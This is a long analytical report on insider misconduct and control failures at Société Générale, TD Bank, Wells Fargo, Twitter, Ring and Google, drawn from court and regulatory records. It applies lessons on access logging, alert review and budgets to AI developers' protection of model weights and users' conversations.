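In July 2008 the Commission bancaire reprimanded Société Générale and fined it 4 million euros, less than a thousandth of the loss. It found that serious weaknesses had persisted throughout 2007 and had made the fraud possible. The Commission rejected the bank's defence that senior management had not known of them, but took into account how quickly the bank had begun to fix them.

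The criminal courts convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, sentenced him to five years in prison, and ordered him to repay the whole 4.9 billion euros. Under French case law at the time, a victim's carelessness did not reduce the damages owed by someone who had intentionally committed a property crime. In 2014 the Cour de cassation abandoned that rule. It upheld the conviction but cancelled the award, because the lower court had found that the bank's own faults contributed to the loss but had still awarded the full amount.

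In September 2016, the Versailles appeal court confirmed the 4.9 billion euro loss, found that the bank's many failings had played a decisive part in it, and set the new amount Kerviel had to pay at 1 million euros (La Semaine Juridique, *Faute contre fraude*, 2016). He had argued that the bank was behind his trades. According to Dufour's *Affaire Kerviel* (2016), the court replied that he could not explain why, if so, he had gone to such lengths to hide them.

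One million euros is about 0.02% of the loss, so it is unlikely to be the court's estimate of Kerviel's share of the blame. In *Societe Generale's position following the ruling of the Versailles Court of appeal*, the bank called the sum realistic given what he could pay. His ability to pay probably explains the figure better, but the court could set it that low only because the bank was also at fault.

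The Cour de cassation (2021) upheld Kerviel's dismissal, holding that the serious gaps in the bank's controls did not make his misconduct any less grave. Under French law, an employer with poor controls may still dismiss the employee who exploited them, but it may recover only a small part of its loss.

### Did the program work in practice?

The courts treated the bank as a victim, but the third question US prosecutors ask about a compliance program still applies. Société Générale discovered the fraud itself, which would count in its favour, but only after many warnings and too late to avoid the loss. The bank's auditors had already recommended tighter controls on how traders changed and cancelled transactions. Managers were slow to adopt them because they thought the activities involved carried little risk.

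Staff at Société Générale ran the program's checks, and the checks found anomalies. A reviewer who measured how many alerts staff had closed, and how quickly, might have been satisfied. The reviewer would have found the fault by sampling closed alerts and asking what evidence, other than the trader's word, had justified closing each one.

In *Kerviel case* (2016), the bank admitted weaknesses but said its controls had failed because of Kerviel's intentional fraud. This is a poor defence because the controls were meant to catch fraud, and anyone committing fraud can be expected to lie when questioned.

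### Log alerts at a technology company

A technology company can easily repeat the bank's mistake. Suppose one team sees an engineer download an unusual amount of code, another sees files go to a personal storage account, and a third sees the engineer in the office at night. The engineer says the download was for a new project, the transfer was a backup, and the late night was to meet a deadline. Each answer is plausible, so each team closes its alert. Someone needs to review all three alerts together and ask the project's manager whether the project exists. If the engineer deletes the files when questioned, the alert should stay open, because deleting them doesn't explain why they were in a personal account.

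Connecting related alerts takes a lot of work. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors searched the bank's trading divisions for other people who had used Kerviel's techniques or shown similar warning signs. They examined 315 employees and found no other fraud of the same kind. The 74 alerts also look clearer now than they did at the time, because the inspectors picked them out knowing whose trades to look for.

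The comparison with banking is weakest for theft. Kerviel had to keep his bets open and replace the fictitious trades that hid them, while real money moved between the bank and its brokers. His fraud kept producing new anomalies, and the loss had to appear in the accounts eventually. An engineer can copy a file once and never touch the company's systems again. Copying doesn't change any account balance, so a developer that wrongly closes the first alert may never get another one.

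Other kinds of misuse are closer to Kerviel's. A tester who keeps asking an unfiltered model for help with break-ins leaves a log entry each time, and so does a support worker who keeps looking up a former partner. A company can also compare the prompt running in production with the version it approved, much as a bank compares its traders' records with its accounts.

A developer suing over copied weights would also find it harder to establish the size of its loss. The French courts could put Société Générale's loss at 4,915,610,154 euros because the bank had sold every position at a known price. The developer would have only an estimate of the damage, and under the French approach it might have to defend its own controls as well as that estimate.

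## TD Bank and Wells Fargo: controls overridden by budgets and sales targets

The TD Bank and Wells Fargo cases concern the prosecutors' second question, whether a compliance program has the resources and authority to function. Société Générale's control staff looked at suspicious trades and believed the trader, but TD Bank's staff never saw most of the transactions they should have checked, because managers kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. At Wells Fargo, sales targets pushed branch staff to break the rules, and the bank dismissed thousands of them without changing the targets.

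TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate reports of cash transactions, and run an inadequate anti-money-laundering program. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the largest bank ever to plead guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

TD admitted everything in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which accompanied the pleas. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), covers the bank's management in more depth. TD neither admits nor denies the order's findings that go beyond the pleas.

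TD had to pay about $3.1 billion. The announced penalties add up to more because some authorities credited TD for payments to others. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks.

| Authority | Announced | Payable after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 1,887 | 1,763 |
| FinCEN | 1,300 | 757 |
| OCC | 450 | 450 |
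| Federal Reserve | 123.5 | 123.5 |
| Total | 3,760 | 3,094 |

### The transactions TD did not screen

US banks must look for signs of money laundering and report what they find to FinCEN. A bank of TD's size needs software that checks transactions against a set of rules, such as one that flags a business depositing unusual amounts of cash. An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether to investigate or report it.

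Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software screened only about 8% of transactions. It did not screen the other 14.6 billion, which were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. These were a mix of lower and higher risk, and most were probably ordinary wages and bills. Investigators identified three networks that laundered about $671 million through the bank. The real total may be higher, since a consultant has until April 2027 to finish reviewing the transactions TD missed.

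TD installed the software in 2008 with its vendor's standard rules. After about 2011, the software did not screen domestic ACH payments (a type of electronic payment), most checks, or transfers between TD accounts. The bank never systematically reviewed these exclusions, and some of its periodic assessments of what the software covered were wrong. The 2017 assessment correctly recorded that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments, but later assessments listed ACH payments as covered, although the software screened only the small international share. According to FinCEN, the error lasted because TD never tested which types of transaction the software covered.

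TD's internal auditors found in 2018 that the software used an outdated list of high-risk countries, and in 2020 that half the required reviews of its rules were three years late. But when they tested the bank's process for assessing laundering risk, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff used them properly. Auditors who test this way can pass a monitoring system without noticing that most transactions never reach it. Their reports to the board's audit committee also generally failed to highlight findings about money laundering.

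TD's handling of Zelle, an app for payments between individuals, shows that a control can exist and still catch almost nothing. In 2020 TD added Zelle to two rules written for wire transfers. One flagged a customer who received at least $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle customers could not move more than $10,000 in 30 days. TD still told the OCC in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle with these rules.

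An AI developer could make the same mistake with model weights. Its alert software might monitor the approved download tool but receive no records from a command-line route that researchers also use. To find such a gap, the developer would have to compare the storage system's record of every file read with the records that reached the alert software, because reviewing the alerts would not reveal what was missing.

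### The flat-cost rule

Senior executives at TD expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge of the program listed working within the flat budget as an accomplishment.

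Each new detection rule produces alerts that take analysts' time, so better detection strains a flat budget. The U.S. Department of Justice says TD added no rules from at least 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN says TD added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts differ slightly on when the additions stopped.

TD made other decisions for the same reason. Adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machines would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers approved only changes to the country rules that did not increase false alarms. From 2018 to 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules. Such tests look just below a threshold for suspicious cases that the rule missed, so without them the bank had little idea what share of suspicious cases its software caught. In 2021 managers called new rules "regrettable spend" unless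 they were absolutely required.

In 2011 TD switched off several rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but they stayed off until late 2022. One of these rules would have produced about 161 alerts on the main account of a laundering network that posed as a jewellery business, and 271 more on accounts controlled by another network.

The bank also had too few people to act on the alerts it did get. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. For much of the period, one employee handled the thousands of requests each year to close suspicious customers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts that the bank had already decided to close.

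Underinvestment explains more of TD's record than old technology does, although the bank's head of anti-money-laundering blamed the technology for the failure to update the rules. The technology was a real obstacle, and TD spent three years on an upgrade it had expected to finish in under one. But the bank also rejected a request for more computer memory during the upgrade because of the cost, and it never set up effective manual checks to compensate.

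### Staff who helped launderers, and staff who reported them

Five TD branch employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to open and maintain accounts for launderers, who used them to move about $39 million to Colombia. The employees were clearly insiders, since their job was to open accounts and issue debit cards. TD's policy allowed 15 debit cards per business account, but its systems didn't enforce the limit, and in some cases the employees issued more than 50. One opened an account while the branch was closed. Some received bribes through Zelle in their own TD accounts.

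In 2019 an internal team noticed the pattern of withdrawals in Colombia and recommended checking whether insiders were involved. TD adopted none of the team's recommendations over the next 18 months. Managers considered changing branch policy but decided against it because it might harm the "customer experience" and would require more staff. FinCEN adds that the officer responsible for the US program told staff to remove a suggestion to "dig deeper for more individuals" from a briefing. TD did not identify any of the five until police arrested one in October 2023.

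A written limit on debit cards did not stop an employee who was taking bribes, and a written ban on copying model weights would be just as weak if the storage system let any engineer copy them.

Da Ying Sze ran the network that moved the most money through TD, about $474 million, and gave branch staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. In July 2020 he made a $372,000 cash transaction at a New York branch while the account's owner sat behind him. In 564 reports on his network's cash transactions, staff did not name him as the person making them.

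Many employees understood that customers were using the bank to launder money. In February 2021, one asked how it could not be money laundering when Sze bought more than $1 million in bank checks in a day, and a colleague replied "oh it 100% is". Later that year, a technologist in compliance asked what "the bad guys" thought of the bank. A manager answered "Easy target" and said the rules were old. Others joked that the bank was convenient for launderers, a reference to its slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank".

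These messages show that the gaps were common knowledge, but joking about them with colleagues didn't count as escalating them. Some branch staff did use the formal channel, referring suspicious activity to the team that investigated it. That team was understaffed and wanted fewer referrals. In August 2020 a senior manager let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about particular customers for 60 days unless the activity changed, which broke the bank's own policy. Several branch employees who were told to stop reporting Sze's network assumed that the bank had accepted the risk.

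### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, tried to sell each customer as many products as possible. Managers set sales goals for branches and bankers, ranked them against each other, and tied pay and promotion to the results. Some employees met their goals by opening accounts without customers' consent. They invented contact details so that customers would not find out, or moved customers' money between accounts to make the new accounts look used.

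In February 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that from 2002 to 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to provide millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretences. In 2016 the bank's own reviews had estimated that about 2.1 million accounts were potentially unauthorised. It raised the estimate to about 3.5 million in 2017, after extending the period it examined.

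In April 2017, Wells Fargo's independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, prepared with an outside law firm. They blamed the misconduct on the sales goals, aggressive management, and a corporate structure that gave Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, too much independence. Her managers called the annual targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Bankers in the other regions could either miss the target or try to meet it by cheating or selling customers products they did not need.

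### What 5,300 dismissals left in place

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between 2011 and 2016, or roughly 1% of the retail staff each year. The figure counted only the people the bank had caught, yet John Stumpf, then the chief executive, took it as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly. The employees who replaced those dismissed faced the same sales goals. The directors found that misconduct allegations and related departures rose fairly steadily from 2007 to late 2013, then fell as scrutiny grew and the bank lowered its goals. The timing supports their view that the goals caused the misconduct, although newspaper coverage in late 2013 may also have deterred some people.

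In 2004, Wells Fargo's internal investigators had already reported a steep rise in cheating, which they attributed to employees' fear of losing their jobs if they missed their sales goals. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals. Wells Fargo did not abolish sales goals for retail products until October 2016, after regulators had fined it $185 million.

In the days after that fine, Stumpf said there had been no incentive to do bad things. The directors' report and the 2020 admissions contradict him, and 5,300 dishonest people are unlikely to have ended up in the same division by chance.

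Likewise, if an AI developer's launch date left no time for two-person approval, dismissing an engineer who skipped it would not fix the root cause.

### Dismissals after calls to the ethics line

Several former Wells Fargo employees said the bank dismissed them for reporting misconduct. CNN reported in 2016 that Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, had called the ethics line and emailed human resources about orders to open fake accounts. Eight days after the email, the bank dismissed him for lateness.

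Findings by the US Labor Department, which investigates complaints of retaliation, are stronger evidence than the former employees' accounts. In April 2017 the department ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager in Los Angeles and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had dismissed him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line. In July 2017 the department ordered the bank to reinstate Claudia Ponce de Leon, a branch manager dismissed in 2011 after she reported similar misconduct. Wells Fargo disputed both orders.

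The directors' lawyers did not find a pattern of retaliation in what they called a limited review. This finding is consistent with the individual cases, but it leaves open how common retaliation was. Staff turnover was high, so some employees who called the ethics line would have left or lost their jobs anyway. A fair test would compare callers' outcomes over the following year with those of colleagues who had similar records and did not call. Any company with an ethics line could make that comparison from its personnel files.

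### Who knew, and who could have acted

The TD rows in this table use information from the U.S. Department of Justice and FinCEN, and the Wells Fargo rows use information from the independent directors' report.

| Who | What they knew | What they did or could have done | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD: monitoring staff | The software did not screen domestic ACH payments or checks | Proposed new rules in 2012, 2019 and 2020 | Managers rejected the proposals or did not act on them |
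| TD: officer responsible for the US program | Understaffing, and the gap in checks by 2017 | Could have told the board about the gap | Needed a superior's approval for budgets and hiring, and did not directly control the monitoring technology |
| TD: global head of anti-money-laundering | The bank's "historical underspend", in a 2019 email | Could have pressed for money and revived postponed projects | The flat-cost rule, which came from senior executives |
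| TD: boards | Understaffing, delays and some audit findings | Could have funded the program | Overly optimistic forecasts, and apparently no report of the main gaps until late |
| Wells Fargo: internal investigators | The link between goals and cheating, by 2004 | Recommended that the bank consider cutting the goals | No power over the goals |
| Wells Fargo: chief risk officer | Concerns about sales practices | Could try to persuade the Community Bank | Business units controlled much of their own risk management |
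| Wells Fargo: Tolstedt | Regional leaders' complaints that the goals were unrealistic | Could have lowered the goals sooner | Her own commitment to the sales model |
| Wells Fargo: board | A notable risk, from 2014 | Could have demanded full figures | Managers told a committee in 2015 of 230 dismissals; directors learned of the 5,300 in 2016 |

The people who best understood the problem had little power to fix it. At TD the main obstacle was money, though the responsible officer also had a legitimate complaint about authority, since the head of monitoring technology reported to someone else. These constraints don't fully explain the officer's conduct. In 2020 the officer was the only person who received reports that repeatedly flagged Sze's companies for extraordinary activity, and later admitted not reading them carefully. FinCEN found that the officer's only comment on the reports was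 to ask to receive them less often.

Wells Fargo could afford its compliance staff, but they depended on the managers they were supposed to restrain. The Community Bank's risk officer reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank.

The boards are harder to judge because neither had all the facts, and managers were largely responsible for that. But TD's directors knew that understaffing was a root cause of the backlogs and did not act in time. Wells Fargo's directors could have asked for the total number of dismissals after newspapers reported the problem in 2013. Directors can't easily spot a problem that nobody reports to them, but they can ask for figures that managers have not provided.

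TD had a compliance program on paper, but prosecutors did not lower its culpability score for having an effective one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) puts the score at 10: the usual 5, plus 5 because senior staff took part in the offence or tolerated it, plus 2 for an earlier regulatory case, minus 2 for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The bank lost some credit for cooperation because it failed to tell prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring.

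### Monitors, growth limits and pay

Toronto-Dominion's chief executive called the guilty plea "a sad day in our history", according to Fortune. By May 2024 the bank had nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in six months and replaced the executives in charge. FinCEN noted that most of these changes came only after investigators had begun looking into the bank.

TD must pay for two outside monitors. The Justice Department's monitor serves for three years and FinCEN's for four, each counted from appointment. The bank is also on probation for five years. Unless the authorities end these terms early, the Justice Department's monitorship will run until at least late 2027 and probation until at least October 2029. BankersOnline reported that the Federal Reserve also ordered the bank to set up a US office to fix the faults and to move parts of its compliance program there from abroad.

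The OCC (2024) restricted the growth of TD's US banking business and added a measure to ensure that the bank spends enough on fixing its controls. These remedies address the flat-cost rule more directly than a fine does. Executives may treat a fine as a one-time price for past savings. Under a growth limit, the bank keeps losing business until its controls improve, so the executives who set budgets have a reason to fund them.

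In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit lasted more than seven years, until June 2025, which suggests either that the faults were serious or that the bank was slow to fix them. In the 2020 settlement, prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it kept to the terms for three years, and they did not impose a monitor.

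Both cases also led to measures against individuals. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or took back more than $130 million in pay from Stumpf and Tolstedt. The OCC later fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation. At TD, FinCEN's monitor must review who took part in the monitoring failures or failed to escalate them, and may recommend that the bank reclaim pay from former employees. This was the first such review FinCEN had imposed.

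Two former mid-level TD employees received prison sentences in July 2026 (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). They had helped to move nearly half a billion dollars, which is far closer to the total for Sze's network than to the $39 million linked to the five insiders. Pay recovery matters for more senior people, who broke no law by keeping a budget flat but earned bonuses while the savings left the bank exposed.

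The growth limit appears to remain in force, but it has not stopped TD from making more money in the United States. Place (2026), in *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches*, reported rapidly rising US profits in August 2026 and plans for 100 new branches. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that the bank said on 3 December that repairing its controls remained essential, while it focused increasingly on managing costs. Cutting costs elsewhere in the bank need not weaken the program, but the monitors will need to check that the compliance budget is not cut again.

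## Twitter: employees who looked up users for a foreign government

In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors accuse a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of opening the private details of more than 6,000 users for the same Saudi official Abouammo dealt with. Twitter had given both men access to the information.

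FBI agent Letitia Wu's *Criminal Complaint* (2019) set out the case against Abouammo and Alzabarah. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial, so what follows about him is mostly allegation. The evidence against Abouammo is firmer because a jury heard it and the Ninth Circuit appeals court reviewed it in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024).

### Two jobs and one lookup tool

Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 as a media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. He helped celebrities, journalists and officials use the service, and passed on their requests for verified accounts and their complaints about impostors. Twitter gave media partnerships managers a tool called Profile Viewer to assess such requests. They could type in a username and see the user's email address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection and can help locate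 a person.

In December 2014 Abouammo met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, in London. Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later Abouammo viewed that account's details, and he did so on six more days by late February. He also looked up an account that had impersonated a Saudi official. Binasaker sent him $300,000 in three payments, two of them after he left Twitter in May 2015.

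Investigators never recovered the two men's WhatsApp messages, so the evidence that Abouammo passed on the details was circumstantial. It was still strong, because the lookups closely followed Binasaker's requests and the first $100,000 arrived in the same month as several of them.

Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer. His job was to keep the service running and did not involve opening individual accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, meaning that he kept an old permission after the rules changed. The trial judge noted that he could see more user data than Abouammo.

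### 5,502 users in a day

According to Wu, Alzabarah flew to Washington to meet Binasaker on 14 May 2015 and stayed for less than 12 hours. He had not opened any user's private data since 24 February. A week after the trip he looked up @mujtahidd, and by 18 November he had opened the data of more than 6,000 users. He opened the data of about 5,502 of them on 14 June, possibly through bulk searches. He continued in July from Saudi Arabia, while on leave that Twitter had approved.

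The best evidence that he passed information on comes from 6 June, when he viewed four users' accounts within half an hour. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users. The note gave one user's phone type and last login, and described another's habit of using encryption.

Saudi police had a lawful way to ask for such data. US law lets a company voluntarily hand over user records if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Twitter granted some Saudi requests on that basis. But Twitter had received no request about two of the four users. For a third, the login time in Binasaker's note was later than Twitter's official reply, so it could not have come from that reply.

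At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that her brother, a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia, had satirized the government on Twitter. She said that the authorities had detained and tortured him over the account and that he had since disappeared. The Ninth Circuit reports her testimony but does not tie his arrest to a particular lookup.

### The warning and the confrontation

Twitter seems to have learned of the problem from outsiders. Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018), which drew on the New York Times, reported that Western officials warned the company in late 2015 that Alzabarah had agreed to spy on users. By then he had been accessing accounts for about six months.

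Twitter confronted him on 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing accounts without authorisation but said he had done it out of curiosity. Twitter put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him from the building. That evening FBI agents watched him drive around with an associate who was calling Binasaker. At seven the next morning he boarded a flight with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email on the way to Saudi Arabia, although Engadget reported that Twitter had fired him.

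Twitter handled his excuse better than Société Générale handled Kerviel's. Taking his laptop also preserved evidence, since the FBI found messages on it in which he told his wife about the Washington trip. But confronting him warned him, so a company that suspects a foreign government is involved should first agree with investigators on when to confront the employee.

Twitter's inquiry found no evidence that he had given data to the Saudis, according to Engadget. The company could see which accounts he had opened but could not search Binasaker's email. Most employers would be in the same position, so they need to treat a lookup without a work reason as misconduct, whether or not they can prove a leak.

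Twitter sent safety alerts to dozens of the affected users but told its own staff very little. According to a former executive quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*, the general counsel described the incident and added, "You can never talk about it." Secrecy may have helped the FBI at first, but it also gave few colleagues reason to be wary of Abouammo, who was still sending them requests on behalf of Saudi officials in early 2016.

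### The verdict and the appeals

When FBI agents visited Abouammo in Seattle in October 2018, he said that Binasaker had paid him for consulting. He went upstairs to find an invoice and emailed them one, but the file's creation time showed that he had just made it.

The jury found him guilty on six of 11 counts: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of fraud, two of money laundering, and falsifying a record. It acquitted him of five other fraud counts. In December 2022 a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and some of the cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

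The Ninth Circuit upheld all the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). The trial court scheduled a resentencing hearing for June 2025.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Abouammo v. United States* that a San Francisco court could not try Abouammo on the false-invoice charge, because he made the invoice in Seattle. The decision concerned only that charge and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

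None of these rulings addressed whether Twitter's controls were adequate. The Saudi dissident Omar Abdulaziz sued the company for negligently failing to stop the spying, but an appeals court ruled that he had sued too late (Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024)).

### A written program under a federal order

Twitter's written rules already forbade everything the two men did. In 2013 both signed an acknowledgement of the company's "Playbook", which required them to follow a security handbook that classed user data as confidential. Staff had to report gifts worth more than $100. Opening a user's private information without a work need was a reportable violation, but Profile Viewer did not stop anyone from doing it.

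Twitter was also under a federal order when the lookups took place in 2014 and 2015. In 2009 intruders had twice taken over its administrative tools, once by guessing a weak password. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, said that for three years almost all of Twitter's employees had been able to reset users' passwords and read their private messages. In 2011 the FTC ordered Twitter to maintain a comprehensive security program, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

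According to Wu, Twitter tightened its controls after December 2015 so that only staff whose duties required user information could access it. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, described much weaker controls in a whistleblower complaint in July 2022. According to a summary by the trial judge in Abouammo's case, Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees could access live production systems and user data. He also alleged that Twitter kept no logs of what engineers did in those systems, left insider threats "virtually unmonitored", and had never complied with the 2011 order.

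Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his complaint was full of inaccuracies. It told CNN that engineering and product staff could access the production systems if they had a specific business justification, but that departments such as sales and finance could not.

Zatko had a grievance, and he described a period that began more than four years after Alzabarah left. But Twitter's answer is compatible with his figure, because engineers and product staff could easily make up half the company. Twitter also didn't say how it checked that a justification was real. The claim about missing logs is harder to reconcile with Abouammo's trial, where prosecutors used Twitter's day-by-day records of his lookups. Twitter may have logged Profile Viewer but not the systems underneath it, in which case an engineer could have read the same data without leaving a record.

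### Ring's customer videos

In May 2023 the FTC sued Ring, an Amazon subsidiary that makes doorbell and home security cameras, over similar access to far more intimate material. According to the complaint, Ring let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos until mid-2017. One employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom".

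A colleague reported him, and a supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not take the report seriously until noticing that the employee watched only women he seemed to find attractive. The FTC said that Ring could not tell how many other employees had done the same, because it did not monitor access to the videos. Ring disputed the allegations and said it had fixed the problems years earlier.

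Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and accept an order with four requirements that bear on insiders:

- It must apply least privilege to employees and contractors.
- It must log and monitor access to customers' videos.
- Staff may watch a recording only for a few permitted purposes, such as when the customer has given express consent or the law requires it.
- It must delete older videos and face data, along with any models and algorithms it built from them.

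The last requirement could be the most expensive for an AI developer. If staff wrongly use customers' data in training, a regulator that follows this precedent could order the company to delete the resulting model.

### A reason for each lookup

Abouammo's supervisor told the FBI that Abouammo had no legitimate business reason to open users' account information, yet Twitter had given managers like him the Profile Viewer tool for their work. These facts are easier to reconcile if permission to use a tool is distinguished from a reason to open a particular record. Handling a complaint about an impostor may be a reason to open the impostor's account, but not to open @mujtahidd on seven days.

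A system can require employees to give a reason before it shows them a user's record. The employee enters the number of a support request, abuse report or legal demand, and the software checks that the case is open, concerns that user and is assigned to that employee. If the check succeeds, the employee sees only the details the case calls for, and access ends when the case closes. The system can also allow employees to override the check in an emergency, with someone reviewing each override the next day.

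Software can't verify the reason an employee gives for looking up a user. As with Kerviel's explanations, someone independent has to check a sample of these reasons against other evidence, such as confirmation from the customer who made the request. Otherwise, staff will learn to type "investigating a complaint" every time.

The table sets some of the two men's lookups against checks that could have flagged them.

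| Lookup | Possible check | How an employee might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Alzabarah opened about 5,502 users' data in a day, out of about 5,726 in the whole of June | A daily limit, and a comparison with the employee's own past use | Spread the lookups over months |
| Alzabarah opened accounts while on leave | Match lookups against leave records | Wait until after the holiday |
| Alzabarah opened @mujtahidd on at least nine days | Flag repeated lookups of one user | Copy everything the first time |
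| Abouammo opened an impostor's email address after Twitter had suspended the account | Refuse access once the case is closed | Look before the suspension |

Alzabarah would have struggled to justify his lookups under such a system, because he was an engineer who kept servers running and had no users' cases to cite. Abouammo's lookups would have been harder to catch, because Binasaker had given Twitter reasons for them. Binasaker reported the impostor's account to Twitter himself, and he sent Abouammo a file arguing that @mujtahidd had broken Twitter's rules. An outsider who recruits an employee can supply the complaints that justify the employee's lookups. A reviewer would need to notice that the same official was behind both complaints, and ask why a manager who could only pass complaints on needed a critic's phone number.

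Like TD's screening software, the check works only on the access routes it covers. If engineers could reach user data directly in the production systems, as Zatko alleged, they could avoid the check.

### Staff access to conversations with AI models

People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans, so AI developers hold records that are often more revealing than an email address. Foreign governments would want some of these records. A later case, over a recording device at OpenAI, also involves allegations of a Saudi connection.

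AI developers have published some rules on who can read users' conversations. In June 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, the company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access them. In August 2025 it said that a small team reviews conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm others, and may refer cases to the police. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read users' conversations by default, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policies. The companies say much less about whether reviewers must have a specific case for each conversation they read, or who checks their access afterwards.

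Contractors may also see a lot of personal data. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's chatbot regularly saw users' names, phone numbers and intimate photos. Meta said it had strict policies on access to personal data. The contractors were doing work Meta had assigned, so this was not insider misuse, but a dishonest contractor would have seen the same data. Removing names and contact details before raters see the conversations would protect users better than asking each rater to give a reason for access.

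Employees should have to give a reason before searching the text of conversations, and the log should record the search terms as well as the conversations opened. Twitter's managers had to know a username to look someone up, but an employee who can search conversations could type in a company's name and find everyone who had discussed its unannounced merger. A developer that asks for a reason only when someone opens a conversation would miss this, since the search results may already contain what the employee wanted.

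## Google: the engineer who copied AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google did not discover the uploads until the end of December 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets.

Ding needed confidential documents for his job, unlike Twitter's Alzabarah, who had no work reason to open users' accounts. To catch Ding, Google therefore had to notice that he was copying the documents or also working for someone else, since asking why he read them would not have exposed him.

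### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its machines built around another company's graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one computer.

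Google uses these systems to train and run large models, but none of the seven categories includes model weights. Someone with the files would still need chips, engineers and a great deal of money to produce a model. Prosecutors argued that the files would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

The known size of the theft grew with further investigation. Google first noticed 66 files, and the original indictment in March 2024 alleged more than 500. By the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages and said that 105 of them contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The Wire China (2026) reported from the courtroom that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the files after uploading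 them.

### His other jobs

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing technology company. He made his first upload, of 129 files, that month. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He spent almost five months in China from late October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf.

By May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups, and prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president as his referee and invented an email account for him. In his slides at the programme's investor conference in Beijing on 24 November, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He was still a Google employee and had not told Google about either business.

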